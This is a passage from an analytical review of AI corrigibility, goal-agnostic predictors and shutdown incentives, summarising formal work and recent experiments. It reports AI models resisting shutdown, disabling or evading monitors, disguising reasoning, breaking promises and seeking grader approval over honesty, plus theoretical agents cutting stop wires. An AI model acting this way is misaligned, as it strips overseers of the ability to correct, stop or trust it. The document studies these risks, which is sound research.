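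porby's case for the foundation also weakens as the assembled agent optimises harder. Attempts to aim a predictor will probably leave small errors, and porby warns that inside a strong enough optimiser, "slight quirks are death". Strong optimisation applied to a simulated character without extreme care would, porby thinks, probably end badly, because the pressures that keep a predictor predicting do not apply to its characters. The foundation is therefore most useful to people who choose not to push the agent as hard as they can.

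### Why people remove the human check

Gwern, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will not choose restraint for long. The first argument is economic. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the whole. If a person takes time *h* to review each decision, a computer takes time *c* to prepare it, and the computer becomes *k* times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of

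$$\frac{h+c}{h+c/k},$$

which can never exceed 1 + *c*/*h*. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay. However fast the program becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as quickly.

The same formula implies that the pressure to remove the reviewer grows as the computer gets faster. If preparation and review each take an hour, removing the reviewer halves the total time. Once the computer is ten times faster, preparation takes six minutes and review still takes an hour, so removing the reviewer makes the process eleven times faster.

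Human checks may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program and chose among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Eventually, people contributed mainly by preparing opening moves. People who stop practising a skill also become worse at checking a machine's work in it.

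A tool can thus become something close to an agent even if nobody changes the software. Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, illustrates this. Gwern points out that huge numbers of drivers follow it and similar services, and that this changes the traffic the services are meant to describe. A driver who follows every instruction without thinking carries out the program's output, much as the loop did for the office manager.

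The economic argument is a strong reason to doubt that a goal-agnostic system will stay a tool, but not to doubt that it will stay goal-agnostic. Software can execute a goal-agnostic predictor's outputs as quickly as those of any other model. The firm gains speed by removing the person, which doesn't require a model with preferences of its own.

Gwern's second argument is that agents learn better, so tools will also be less intelligent. A learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes". With random examples, it needs on the order of a thousand to locate the point to within 0.1% of the line's length. If it can halve the remaining interval with each example it chooses, it needs about ten. In practice, exploration can matter even more. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not include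 a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Gwern also argues that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose only to communicate. This holds only if the agent has learned when acting would not help. The argument is also about ability rather than safety, since an agent that could behave like a tool may not do so.

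The learning argument defines action very broadly. For Gwern, actions include selecting which parts of the input a network focuses on, how long it computes and which examples it studies. None of these requires a preference about the world. Modern language models predict better by drawing selectively on earlier words, and a training procedure can select useful examples without the trained model having goals. Learning from real-world experiments is a harder case, because someone or something must act to obtain the data. Gwern shows that a capable system benefits from action somewhere in its development, but not that the finished model must have goals.

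Gwern warns that even a system that only predicts might, if it is clever enough to plan, contain planning processes that behave like agents. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model from 2020, proved good at playing agents after learning only to predict text. On porby's account, GPT-3 was simulating characters and did not share their aims. That distinction makes little difference once software carries out the characters' decisions.

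### Do useful systems need goals of their own?

Drexler disputes that economic pressure leads to general agents with goals of their own. People value AI for what it does, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and a collection of specialised services could provide all of that. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep growing without any part having to rewrite itself. Drexler concludes that general, self-modifying agents offer "no compelling value".

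Drexler and Gwern disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. The AI services Drexler describes include agents with stable, limited tasks, and he accepts that the need for speed will lead people to give machines direct control in fields such as missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep making the larger decisions. A system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also suggest excellent options, and the time a person takes to choose among them rarely matters. People can take their time even when planning a fast response. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy provides for immediate retaliation.

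This is a convincing account of why leaders will want to keep their authority, but it doesn't show that they will use it well. Drexler imagines an official under time pressure scanning a list of presumably excellent options and choosing by instinct. That official may contribute little more than the chess players who chose among their program's suggestions. Drexler also says that there is no sharp boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. Connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and some people will deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. He expects general agents to appear eventually unless someone prevents it.

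porby accepts most of the pressure that Gwern describes. The *FAQ* grants that those who compete will beat those who don't, that a system strongly optimised for a goal will outperform one that isn't, and that small increases in agency are often useful. porby's reply is that a badly specified optimiser is useless as well as unsafe. If the office manager's agent pursued nothing but a low price, it might order a broken printer, and the manager would stop using it. The stronger the optimiser and the more complicated its surroundings, the more ways it has to satisfy the instruction without doing what the user wanted. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer systems that use a predictor's understanding of people to work out what they mean.

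Some of porby's readers expect people to add goals anyway. One argued that if turning a goal-agnostic model into a goal-seeking one is easy and brings wealth or power, someone will do it, and that even a single defector could cause a catastrophe. porby agreed that people will build such agents but doubted that the most dangerous designs would reward them better than agents built on predictors. This reply is more reassuring about ordinary companies than about a single defector, who might be reckless or misjudge the rewards.

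Another reader imagined a stock-trading company that tells an AI system to maximise profits. If the system trades illegally on inside information and hides it well, other investors bear the cost and the company keeps the money, so the optimiser is useful to the company. The company might also misjudge its control over the system and discover the mistake only after doing irreversible damage. porby replied that such behaviour may not be easy for a system to find, and that many smaller, visible failures would probably come first. porby suggested that legal liability could then push careless companies to improve, but did not call this a guarantee.

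The trading example shows a gap in porby's reply. Users have a reason to abandon an optimiser when its failures hurt them and they notice. If the harm falls on other people or stays hidden, the market may reward the behaviour that makes the system dangerous.

### The agents on sale in late 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling consumers agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases. Gwern had anticipated the appeal, writing that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about which route to drive. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out, since similar models also power chatbots that only answer questions. But developers have also used this separation to add the execution step he hoped they would leave out.

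These products fit Drexler's account despite his doubts about agents. They carry out tasks that their users choose, so he would probably count them as agent services. They also match porby's expectation that people would build agents on top of predictors. But they weaken the claim that a badly specified optimiser is useless, because customers pay for agents without writing down everything they want. An imperfect specification is evidently good enough for many errands, which gives developers a reason to let the agents do more. When an agent has a payment card, the user approves the original instruction rather than each purchase, so a mistake in that instruction can cost money before anyone reads the agent's output.

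## Will a goal-agnostic system accept shutdown and correction?

An ideal goal-agnostic model has no reason to resist shutdown or correction, but a character it simulates may have one. The model also has no reason to help with either, for example by repairing a broken stop button.

### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine programmers who have given an agent a goal, suspect that the goal contains mistakes, and fit a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Soares and colleagues want a utility function that meets five criteria:

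1. The agent has a reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects, it pursues the goal the programmers gave it.

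An ordinary maximiser fails the second criterion, even without any fear of death, because it expects to achieve more of its goal by staying on. Suppose it gets 10 units of value if it keeps running and 2 if it shuts down. There is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and the agent can cut the button's wire first, losing 1 unit of value. Leaving the wire alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and cutting it has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent cuts it.

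One repair is to give the agent a bonus of 8 units for shutting down. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so cutting the wire would just lose a unit. But the bonus has to be about right. With a bonus of 5, leaving the wire alone is worth 8.5 and the agent still cuts it. With a bonus of 12, shutdown is worth 14 and the agent wants someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove that too small a bonus gives an agent reason to prevent shutdown and too large a bonus gives it reason to cause one. An agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

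The right payment also changes with the agent's fortunes. If a lucky contract raises the value of running to 30, a payment of 8 leaves shutdown 20 units short. Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, a technique from Stuart Armstrong in which the payment adjusts itself. Write $U_N$ for the original goal and $U_S$ for a goal that rewards shutting down properly. After the agent's first action *a*, the payment is

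$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a],$$

which is 10 − 2 = 8 in the example. The agent now shuts down when someone presses the button, and it will not spend anything to make a press more or less likely in the simple way just described.

It still fails the fourth criterion. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machinery halt on command would take 0.1 units of effort. If the agent omits the stop command, a shutdown goes badly and $U_S$ falls from 2 to, say, −50. The payment then rises from 8 to 60, which brings the total back to 10. Including the stop command would give only 9.9 after subtracting the effort, so the agent omits it, however bad the result would be. A fixed payment of 8 would have kept the agent careful here, but it could not have adjusted for the contract.

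The adjustment can also make the agent press its own shutdown button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the adjustment raises the value of the other case to match. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. In a more serious setting, the same reasoning could lead it to take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

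Penalties for tampering don't solve the problem either, because the agent still gains by finding tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. Even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once might hurt someone. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. Nayebi (2026) has since proposed giving the agent several utility functions in order of priority, as a formal solution to a related off-switch game.

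### How an ideal predictor measures up

porby's answer is to start with a system that doesn't maximise anything in the outside world. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* goes through the five criteria for an ideal predictor, whose score depends only on the accuracy of its next output.

The predictor trivially meets the second and third criteria. Its score doesn't depend on the state of the button, so the 10 and the 2 don't influence its output. Biasing that output to protect or press the button would only lower its score. porby assumes there are no self-fulfilling predictions, which could let the predictor pick the answer that kept it running. The same reasoning applies to correction, since the predictor's present score doesn't depend on what its parameters will be after retraining.

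The predictor doesn't meet the first criterion by itself, because nothing in it responds to a shutdown button. The surrounding software responds by no longer calling the model. porby thinks this is enough for most sensible uses. If the predictor has helped set up dangerous machinery, people will need a careful sequence of steps to stop that machinery, and they may have to ask the predictor for those steps, as they would for any other task.

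The predictor doesn't meet the last two criteria as written. It has no preference about whether new agents obey shutdown commands, so a plan it writes may include an agent that doesn't. porby proposes checking such a plan like any other dangerous plan. The predictor also doesn't pursue the programmers' goal, which porby considers an advantage because a strong optimiser easily goes wrong with an imperfect goal.

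A pocket calculator would meet the second and third criteria as well as the predictor does. Soares and colleagues say that simple machines are easy to switch off, and that the difficulty begins when a system is intelligent and independent enough to consider disabling the switch. porby's claim is therefore interesting only if a predictor can become that capable without developing preferences about what happens. The *FAQ* attributes the difficulty of corrigibility to maximisation over states of the world, and argues that a capable system that doesn't maximise in this way leaves designers more options.

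### When the predictor plays the maximiser

Suppose someone gives the predictor a log of the maximiser's past decisions. The log lists the values of 10 and 2, the even chance of a press and the value lost by cutting the wire, and shows the maximiser taking the most valuable option every time. The predictor will give nearly all its probability to an entry in which the maximiser cuts the wire. The predictor gains nothing from the cut, but if software carries out each entry, it will cut the wire anyway. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise claims that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

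porby calls the character's resistance trajectory-level instrumental behaviour, because it belongs to the sequence of outputs. Model-level instrumental behaviour would mean the predictor distorting its probabilities for some end of its own. The distinction matters to a researcher who inspects the network, but it doesn't protect the wire.

How far the character can resist shutdown depends on what it can access. It acts only while the software keeps requesting the next entry, so an operator can end the run mid-sentence if the stop command is in a part of the software that the character can't alter. But if the character can run commands on the same computer, it may be able to delete the stop command or start a second copy of the loop elsewhere. For this reason, one commenter on the *FAQ* wanted porby's warning about misuse to also cover accidental loss of control.

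Most characters are not such single-minded maximisers. *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* (Raymond D, 2024) describes an agent that plays a game well and still rarely resists shutdown. The agent is a decision transformer, a predictor trained on records of games with the final score written at the start of each. To make it play well, a user writes in a high score and lets it predict the moves.

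In Raymond D's Shutdown Game, one player tries to get a high score on an Atari video game. A supervisor has a 1% chance per game of pressing a button that stops the player and cuts the score to zero. The player can disconnect the button for free while making any other move. A maximiser would disconnect it immediately. The decision transformer instead estimates which action a high-scoring player would have taken, and by Bayes' rule

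$$P(\text{action}\mid\text{score})\propto P(\text{score}\mid\text{action})\,P(\text{action}).$$

Suppose one recorded player in 1,000 disconnected the button. Disconnecting avoids a shutdown that would have spoiled 1% of games, so it makes a high score about 1% more likely. The button is therefore disconnected in 0.101% of high-scoring games, compared with 0.100% of all games. The model almost never disconnects it, even though doing so would help.

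The model is restrained because disconnecting the button is rare in the records and helps little. A commenter pointed out that someone might ask for a score so high that players almost never reached it with the button connected. If only one connected game in 10,000 escaped shutdown, the same formula would put the chance of disconnecting at about 91%. Raymond D replied that the model might still avoid an action that was rare in its data. But the formula multiplies how common an action is by how much it helps, so a large enough advantage would make disconnecting likely unless it never appeared in the data.

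Another commenter asked where skilled play would come from if the first records were mostly random. Developers might keep the best games, train on them, generate new games and repeat. Every round would favour players who disconnected the button. With a 1% advantage per round, these players would grow from one in 1,000 to a majority in nearly 700 rounds. If the supervisor pressed the button in half of all games, the same change would take about ten rounds. Repeating this selection gradually turns a predictor of players into something much closer to a maximiser.

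### Accepting correction and helping with it

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to "at least tolerate and preferably assist" its programmers. Tolerating correction can be called passive corrigibility, and assisting with it can be called active corrigibility. They also want the agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage.

Suppose a software update disconnects the office manager's stop control from the agent that buys printers. A passively corrigible agent keeps buying. It did not break the control, and it would have stopped if the control had worked. An actively corrigible agent tells the manager that the control is disconnected. A goal-agnostic model might also produce a warning, but only if the context makes one likely, for instance if it is simulating a conscientious assistant who has just read an error message about the control.

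An agent that reliably gives such warnings prefers a world where the control works and the manager knows about any faults. If it has that preference whatever its input, it isn't goal agnostic. The most ambitious accounts of corrigibility require this kind of preference.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, uses the word in what he calls the broadest possible sense. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI and fix any mistakes, keep him informed, clarify his preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. He thinks an *act-based* agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences, could do this because those preferences usually include keeping the agent correctable.

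This agent turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer wants it to at that moment, so it needs no carefully balanced reward. Cutting the wire also scores badly, because the overseer would object. In one version, the agent rates each action by predicting how happy the overseer would be with it. Christiano argues that it is much easier to predict that people don't want a machine to mislead them than to deceive them successfully, so an agent clever enough to deceive should also be able to predict the objection.

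Christiano contrasts this with an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it shares with its overseer. A small difference between their goals would make them adversaries, because a correction that served the overseer's goals would damage the agent's. An act-based agent that slightly misunderstands its overseer still knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected. He therefore expects nearly corrigible agents to help make themselves, and the systems they build, more corrigible. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam.

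Yudkowsky was more doubtful, worrying that a system might learn corrigible behaviour while it was weaker than people and then apply the same principle in an unforeseen way once it was more intelligent. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasoned, rather than being a rule it could reconsider. But he conceded that a system that learns corrigibility from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations and would need some other protection against this.

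In *0. CAST* (short for "corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) doesn't share Christiano's expectation that training on people's immediate preferences will produce corrigibility automatically. He wants developers to train for it directly, as the system's only top-level goal. He regards obedience, caution, openness and willingness to accept shutdown as results of one fairly simple property.

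Corrigibility has to be the only goal because any other goal would give the system a reason to resist correction. A system that also wanted to cure a disease, for example, would have some reason to resist a correction that threatened the cure. Under CAST, the system works on the cure because its principals (the people it answers to) asked it to, and it stops when they ask it to. Harms thinks corrigibility is almost unique among useful goals in giving a system no reason to protect the goal itself.

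Like Christiano, Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible system would help its developers make it fully corrigible. He also saw reasons it might become less corrigible over time, and did not know which tendency would be stronger. He later added that his mathematical measure of corrigibility had failed badly and that he had found a flaw in the argument that nearly corrigible systems would move toward full corrigibility. He thinks it would be wiser to stop developing such systems for now.

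An agent like the ones Christiano and Harms describe would be corrigible but not goal agnostic, because in every situation it would want particular people to understand it and be able to change it. It might also act on the world to keep things that way. It matters who those people are, since an agent this faithful to its principals will serve harmful ones too. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano agreed that an AI enforcing a treaty could not be open to correction by either party, and suggested a court instead.

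### Myopia as a route to corrigibility

Value myopia removes only one reason to resist shutdown: a value-myopic agent loses nothing if someone shuts it down tomorrow. It may still resist an interruption that would reduce its reward now. It may also score its current action by an estimate of long-term value, as MONA's agents do, and then it will disable its off switch whenever doing so scores higher than leaving it alone.

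Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for doing this. It starts with almost any goal and builds a corrigible version in four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse any update at no cost. An update here means a change of goal or a shutdown command that arrives through an approved channel.
2. Set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent cares only about its current reward.
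3. Reward each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them. Add a small fixed bonus, δ, if it accepts them.
4. Pay this reward when the agent chooses the action, before anything happens as a result.

If *Q* is the predicted long-term value of an action under the original goal, the new reward in situation *s* is

$$R_C(s,a)=Q(s,a\text{ while refusing updates})+\delta\cdot[\text{accepts updates}],$$

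where the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it doesn't.

The earlier example shows why this works. Let δ be 0.5:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the wire, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.5 |
| Cut the wire, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Cut the wire, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent ignores the shutdown button if it can and cuts the wire if it can't. After the transformation, its best choice is to leave the wire alone and accept shutdown. Cutting the wire is now wasteful, because the agent calculates as though it could ignore every press without losing anything.

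The bonus avoids the problem with the payment of 8 because it rewards the agent for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives. The agent therefore gains nothing by getting the button pressed, and any positive bonus is enough. The arm that presses the button on tails is also useless, because the calculation assumes that the agent refuses the update, so pressing the button doesn't change the result.

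Hudson's main theorem covers every goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if it were guaranteed to keep its goal through all approved updates. Until the first request for an update, the transformed agent also performs exactly as well on the original goal as the original agent would have. This second claim assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal can do better by the original goal's standard, and that the transformed agent has no incentive to stop people from interrupting it partway through an action.

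"Better" here means better at the original goal, so a harmful goal stays harmful until someone sends a correction. The transformation also doesn't prevent an agent from damaging the button by accident. If cutting the wire carried no penalty, the two accepting rows in the table would tie at 10.5, so designers have to attach at least a small penalty to tampering. Hudson's theorem, like the one behind MONA, doesn't cover the superrational reasoning in the button game.

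To satisfy the fourth criterion, Hudson adds a penalty for creating incorrigible agents. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Nobody has this list, although Hudson suggests that in the short term it could consist of training a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

The method also depends on good predictions of what would happen if the agent refused updates. Hudson has a second part of the agent's own network make these predictions. If training rewards that part only for accuracy, it may steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two predictors compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

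### Tests of the transformation

Hudson first tested the method on a small grid. To reach its target, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of ordering a shutdown. One tile was an approved channel and the other wasn't, and each had a button that disabled it. The intended behaviour was to disable the unapproved tile, leave the approved one working, and accept its order. Hudson trained each method 64 times. With both tiles active, the results were:

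| Training method | Accepted the approved shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

Since the approved tile gave its order only 90% of the time, 89% is about as high as the figure could go. When neither tile could send an approved order, the transformed agent reached its target every time. In the third row, agents that couldn't refuse the order often learned to stop it from arriving, which supports the warning from Soares and colleagues about blocking one form of resistance at a time. The theory also predicts that a large reward for shutdown would make agents keep stepping back onto the tile until it gave the order, but Hudson did not observe this.

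In a second grid, an agent collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Over 32 training runs for each method, transformed agents accepted the change 95–98% of the time, while ordinarily trained agents accepted it about 5% of the time. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so 96% of the time when fruit was plentiful, but only 74% when it was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit. When fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 pieces each, compared with 7.8 for ordinarily trained agents.

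The last experiment gave three language models 64 programming problems whose tests could only be passed by cheating. Hudson told the models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time on average (GLM-5-Turbo on every problem, Kimi-K2.5 on 88% and GPT-OSS-120B on 33%). With a prompt that described the transformed goal, the average fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about as often as before, and the monitor caught nearly all of it in every version.

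These numbers are weaker evidence than the grid results because the drop may show only that the models followed instructions. The original prompt included avoiding the monitor in the goal, and the transformed prompt explicitly told the models not to switch it off. Hudson expects the method to work more reliably if developers apply it during training, but has not yet tested that on language models.

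### Which property implies which?

Goal agnosticism implies passive corrigibility for the model itself, at least in the ideal case. A system resists shutdown to protect a goal, and the model has no goal that shutdown would interfere with. Goal agnosticism doesn't imply passive corrigibility for the characters the model simulates or the software around it, and it doesn't imply active corrigibility even for the model.

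Corrigibility doesn't imply goal agnosticism. A CAST agent is one counterexample, and a transformed agent is a less obvious one. The transformed agent's reward depends only on its situation and its chosen action, which resembles porby's requirement that a system value only its mapping from inputs to outputs. But until an update arrives, it behaves just like an agent that wants the original goal, except that it makes no effort to resist the update. It can therefore be described as having standing preferences about the world, so it fails porby's preference condition. It could still pass the sampling condition, which counts only optimisers that won't accept correction.

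Hudson's results also show that corrigibility and myopia are distinct. A value-myopic agent can be incorrigible, as the wire example shows, while a CAST agent might plan years ahead to keep its principals in control. The two are more closely linked in agents that people can interrupt mid-action. Hudson proves that an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can be indifferent to such interruptions only if its reward doesn't depend on what its actions later cause. The agent may still predict those effects and base its choices on them, as the transformed agent does, so it isn't necessarily consequence-blind.

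A goal-agnostic model could also simulate an actively corrigible character. The model would still have no aims of its own, but the character would report a broken stop button because a conscientious assistant would. This is close to what porby hopes for. However, the character lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. porby treats each new word as handing control to a successor that has the same model but a slightly different context. Over a long task, the character can drift, so the shutdown command may reach a character that the developers never tested.

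## Do today's trained models have these properties?

Nobody has shown that a current AI assistant is goal agnostic, and the best evidence, from models partway through heavy reinforcement learning, counts against it. The better assistants do nearly always stop when an authorised operator tells them to. All of these models have had a lot of training beyond text prediction, and porby's case for goal agnosticism depends mostly on models being trained to predict.

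### What further training changes

Training on prediction penalises each output separately, whereas reinforcement learning on a distant reward scores only the result of many outputs. Suppose a coding model takes 200 steps and then earns one point if its program passes every test. It could take the same steps and earn the same point whether it preferred to help the user, to make the tests pass, or to get a high score from the grader (the automatic process that scores its work). The reward therefore doesn't determine which of these preferences the model learns.

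Further training may build the assistant character's values into the model, so that they no longer depend on the context. In the *FAQ*, porby estimated that such training had moved the assistants of 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2, only slightly away from ideal goal agnosticism. porby noted that users could still get these models out of character with unusual prompts, which suggested that the values still depended at least partly on the context.

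OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that further training had clearly worsened the model's calibration on a set of exam questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby suggests that the reward was too coarse. If one score adds up niceness and correctness, a model can get the same total by being very nice and often wrong, and because the score doesn't include calibration, the model can lose it without being penalized. porby did not treat the loss of calibration as evidence of goal-seeking. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the episode showed that further training could damage a useful property of predictors without anyone intending it.

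porby was more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with distant, sparse rewards. Such training usually fails when it starts from nothing, because the learner almost never stumbles on the reward. A model that is already capable finds the reward much more often, and may learn unpredictable intermediate aims along the way. porby expected the results to become useless before they became dangerous, but wasn't sure, and wanted developers to keep to more tightly constrained methods. They have instead scaled up reinforcement learning enormously.

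### Do models pursue the grader's approval?

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's approval and a model that tries to do what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

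They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If *f* is the use of list comprehensions, the grader gap is

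$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f\;-\;\text{rate of } f \text{ when the user wants } f.$$

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The documents had to give the grader and users opposing preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. They also described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models tend to recognise such a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised the test and sided with the user.

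Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

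They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European regulation. This growth was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less.

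The most striking result concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its work only by using it. The documents set a grader that rewarded finishing at any cost against leaders who demanded honesty, or the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates, over about 300 runs per condition:

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
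|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. The experiment showed that its honesty depended largely on what it expected to score well. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model had an incentive to falsify a report to regulators.

Training a model to cheat on tests widened the gap further. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to do this. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, that these results match Redwood's own impression of how thoroughly each model had learned to cheat.

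These results don't show how strongly any released model seeks reward. The o3 checkpoints were unfinished, and o3 is old by the standards of late 2026. The evidence from newer models is less direct, since a model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward. Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. It also found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of which environments it could exploit, and that altering its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour.

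Reward-seeking is a serious problem for goal agnosticism because the grader's approval is an event outside the model, and a model that chooses its outputs to win approval is not consequence-blind. It is less clear whether such a model also fails porby's preference condition. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property a model has on a particular kind of input, so a model might seek approval in coding tasks and nowhere else. That preference would be conditional, like a simulated chess player's wish to win. The model might even be simulating an AI in training that wants a high score. But if the model seeks approval in most of the work people give it, they lose much of the benefit that goal agnosticism was supposed to bring.

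### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons training might produce a model that seeks reward also apply to other goals. A "fitness-seeker" wants to do well in the process that selects which behaviour survives training and reaches users. This goal is simple and applies in every training task. A "schemer", by contrast, seeks approval as a means to some long-term goal. That takes an extra step of reasoning that no training task requires, so the step may gradually disappear.

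One kind of fitness-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Another cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted total of the rewards that follow. If training gives a single undiscounted reward at the end, the two behave identically. They differ when different actions earn different returns, as under MONA, which favours the second kind. Redwood thinks the second kind may be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible. A third kind, the *influence-seeker*, wants developers to select and deploy it, and will give up reward now to achieve this.

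The first two kinds, like the network Wei Dai imagined, could be very short-sighted and still not be goal agnostic, because their goal is for the reward system to record a high number. Such models might also be fairly easy to control. If developers used one copy to monitor another, the monitor would have little reason to hide the other copy's misbehaviour, because it would get reward for reporting it.

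Redwood also expects developers to notice reward-seekers early. Developers could run an "honest test" by truthfully offering a model control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. A pure reward-seeker would accept if it believed the offer, even though this might stop its developers from deploying it. An influence-seeker would refuse to avoid being detected. Developers who keep training until the warning signs disappear might therefore replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which is harder to detect.

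A fitness-seeker's behavior depends heavily on whose rewards it responds to. If it cares only about the score its developers will give in the next few minutes, outsiders have little influence over it. But Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that some models may also respond to remote incentives from people or AIs with no access to the developer's systems. For example, someone might publicly promise to run and reward copies of any model that helps them now. *Fitness-Seekers* raises a more speculative case, in which a model expects some future AI to take over and reward the models that helped it. Such a model could behave like a schemer even though it wants only reward.

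Short training episodes therefore don't guarantee short-range preferences. Redwood would like developers to favour models that respond only to the developers' own incentives, but calls its analysis speculative. The o3 experiments don't show whether o3 is such a model, because the grader in the invented documents was OpenAI's own.

### Do models resist shutdown?

In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them, in the user's instructions, to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and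 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

The main rebuttal is that the models had conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure.

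| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Explicit priority for shutdown over the maths | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
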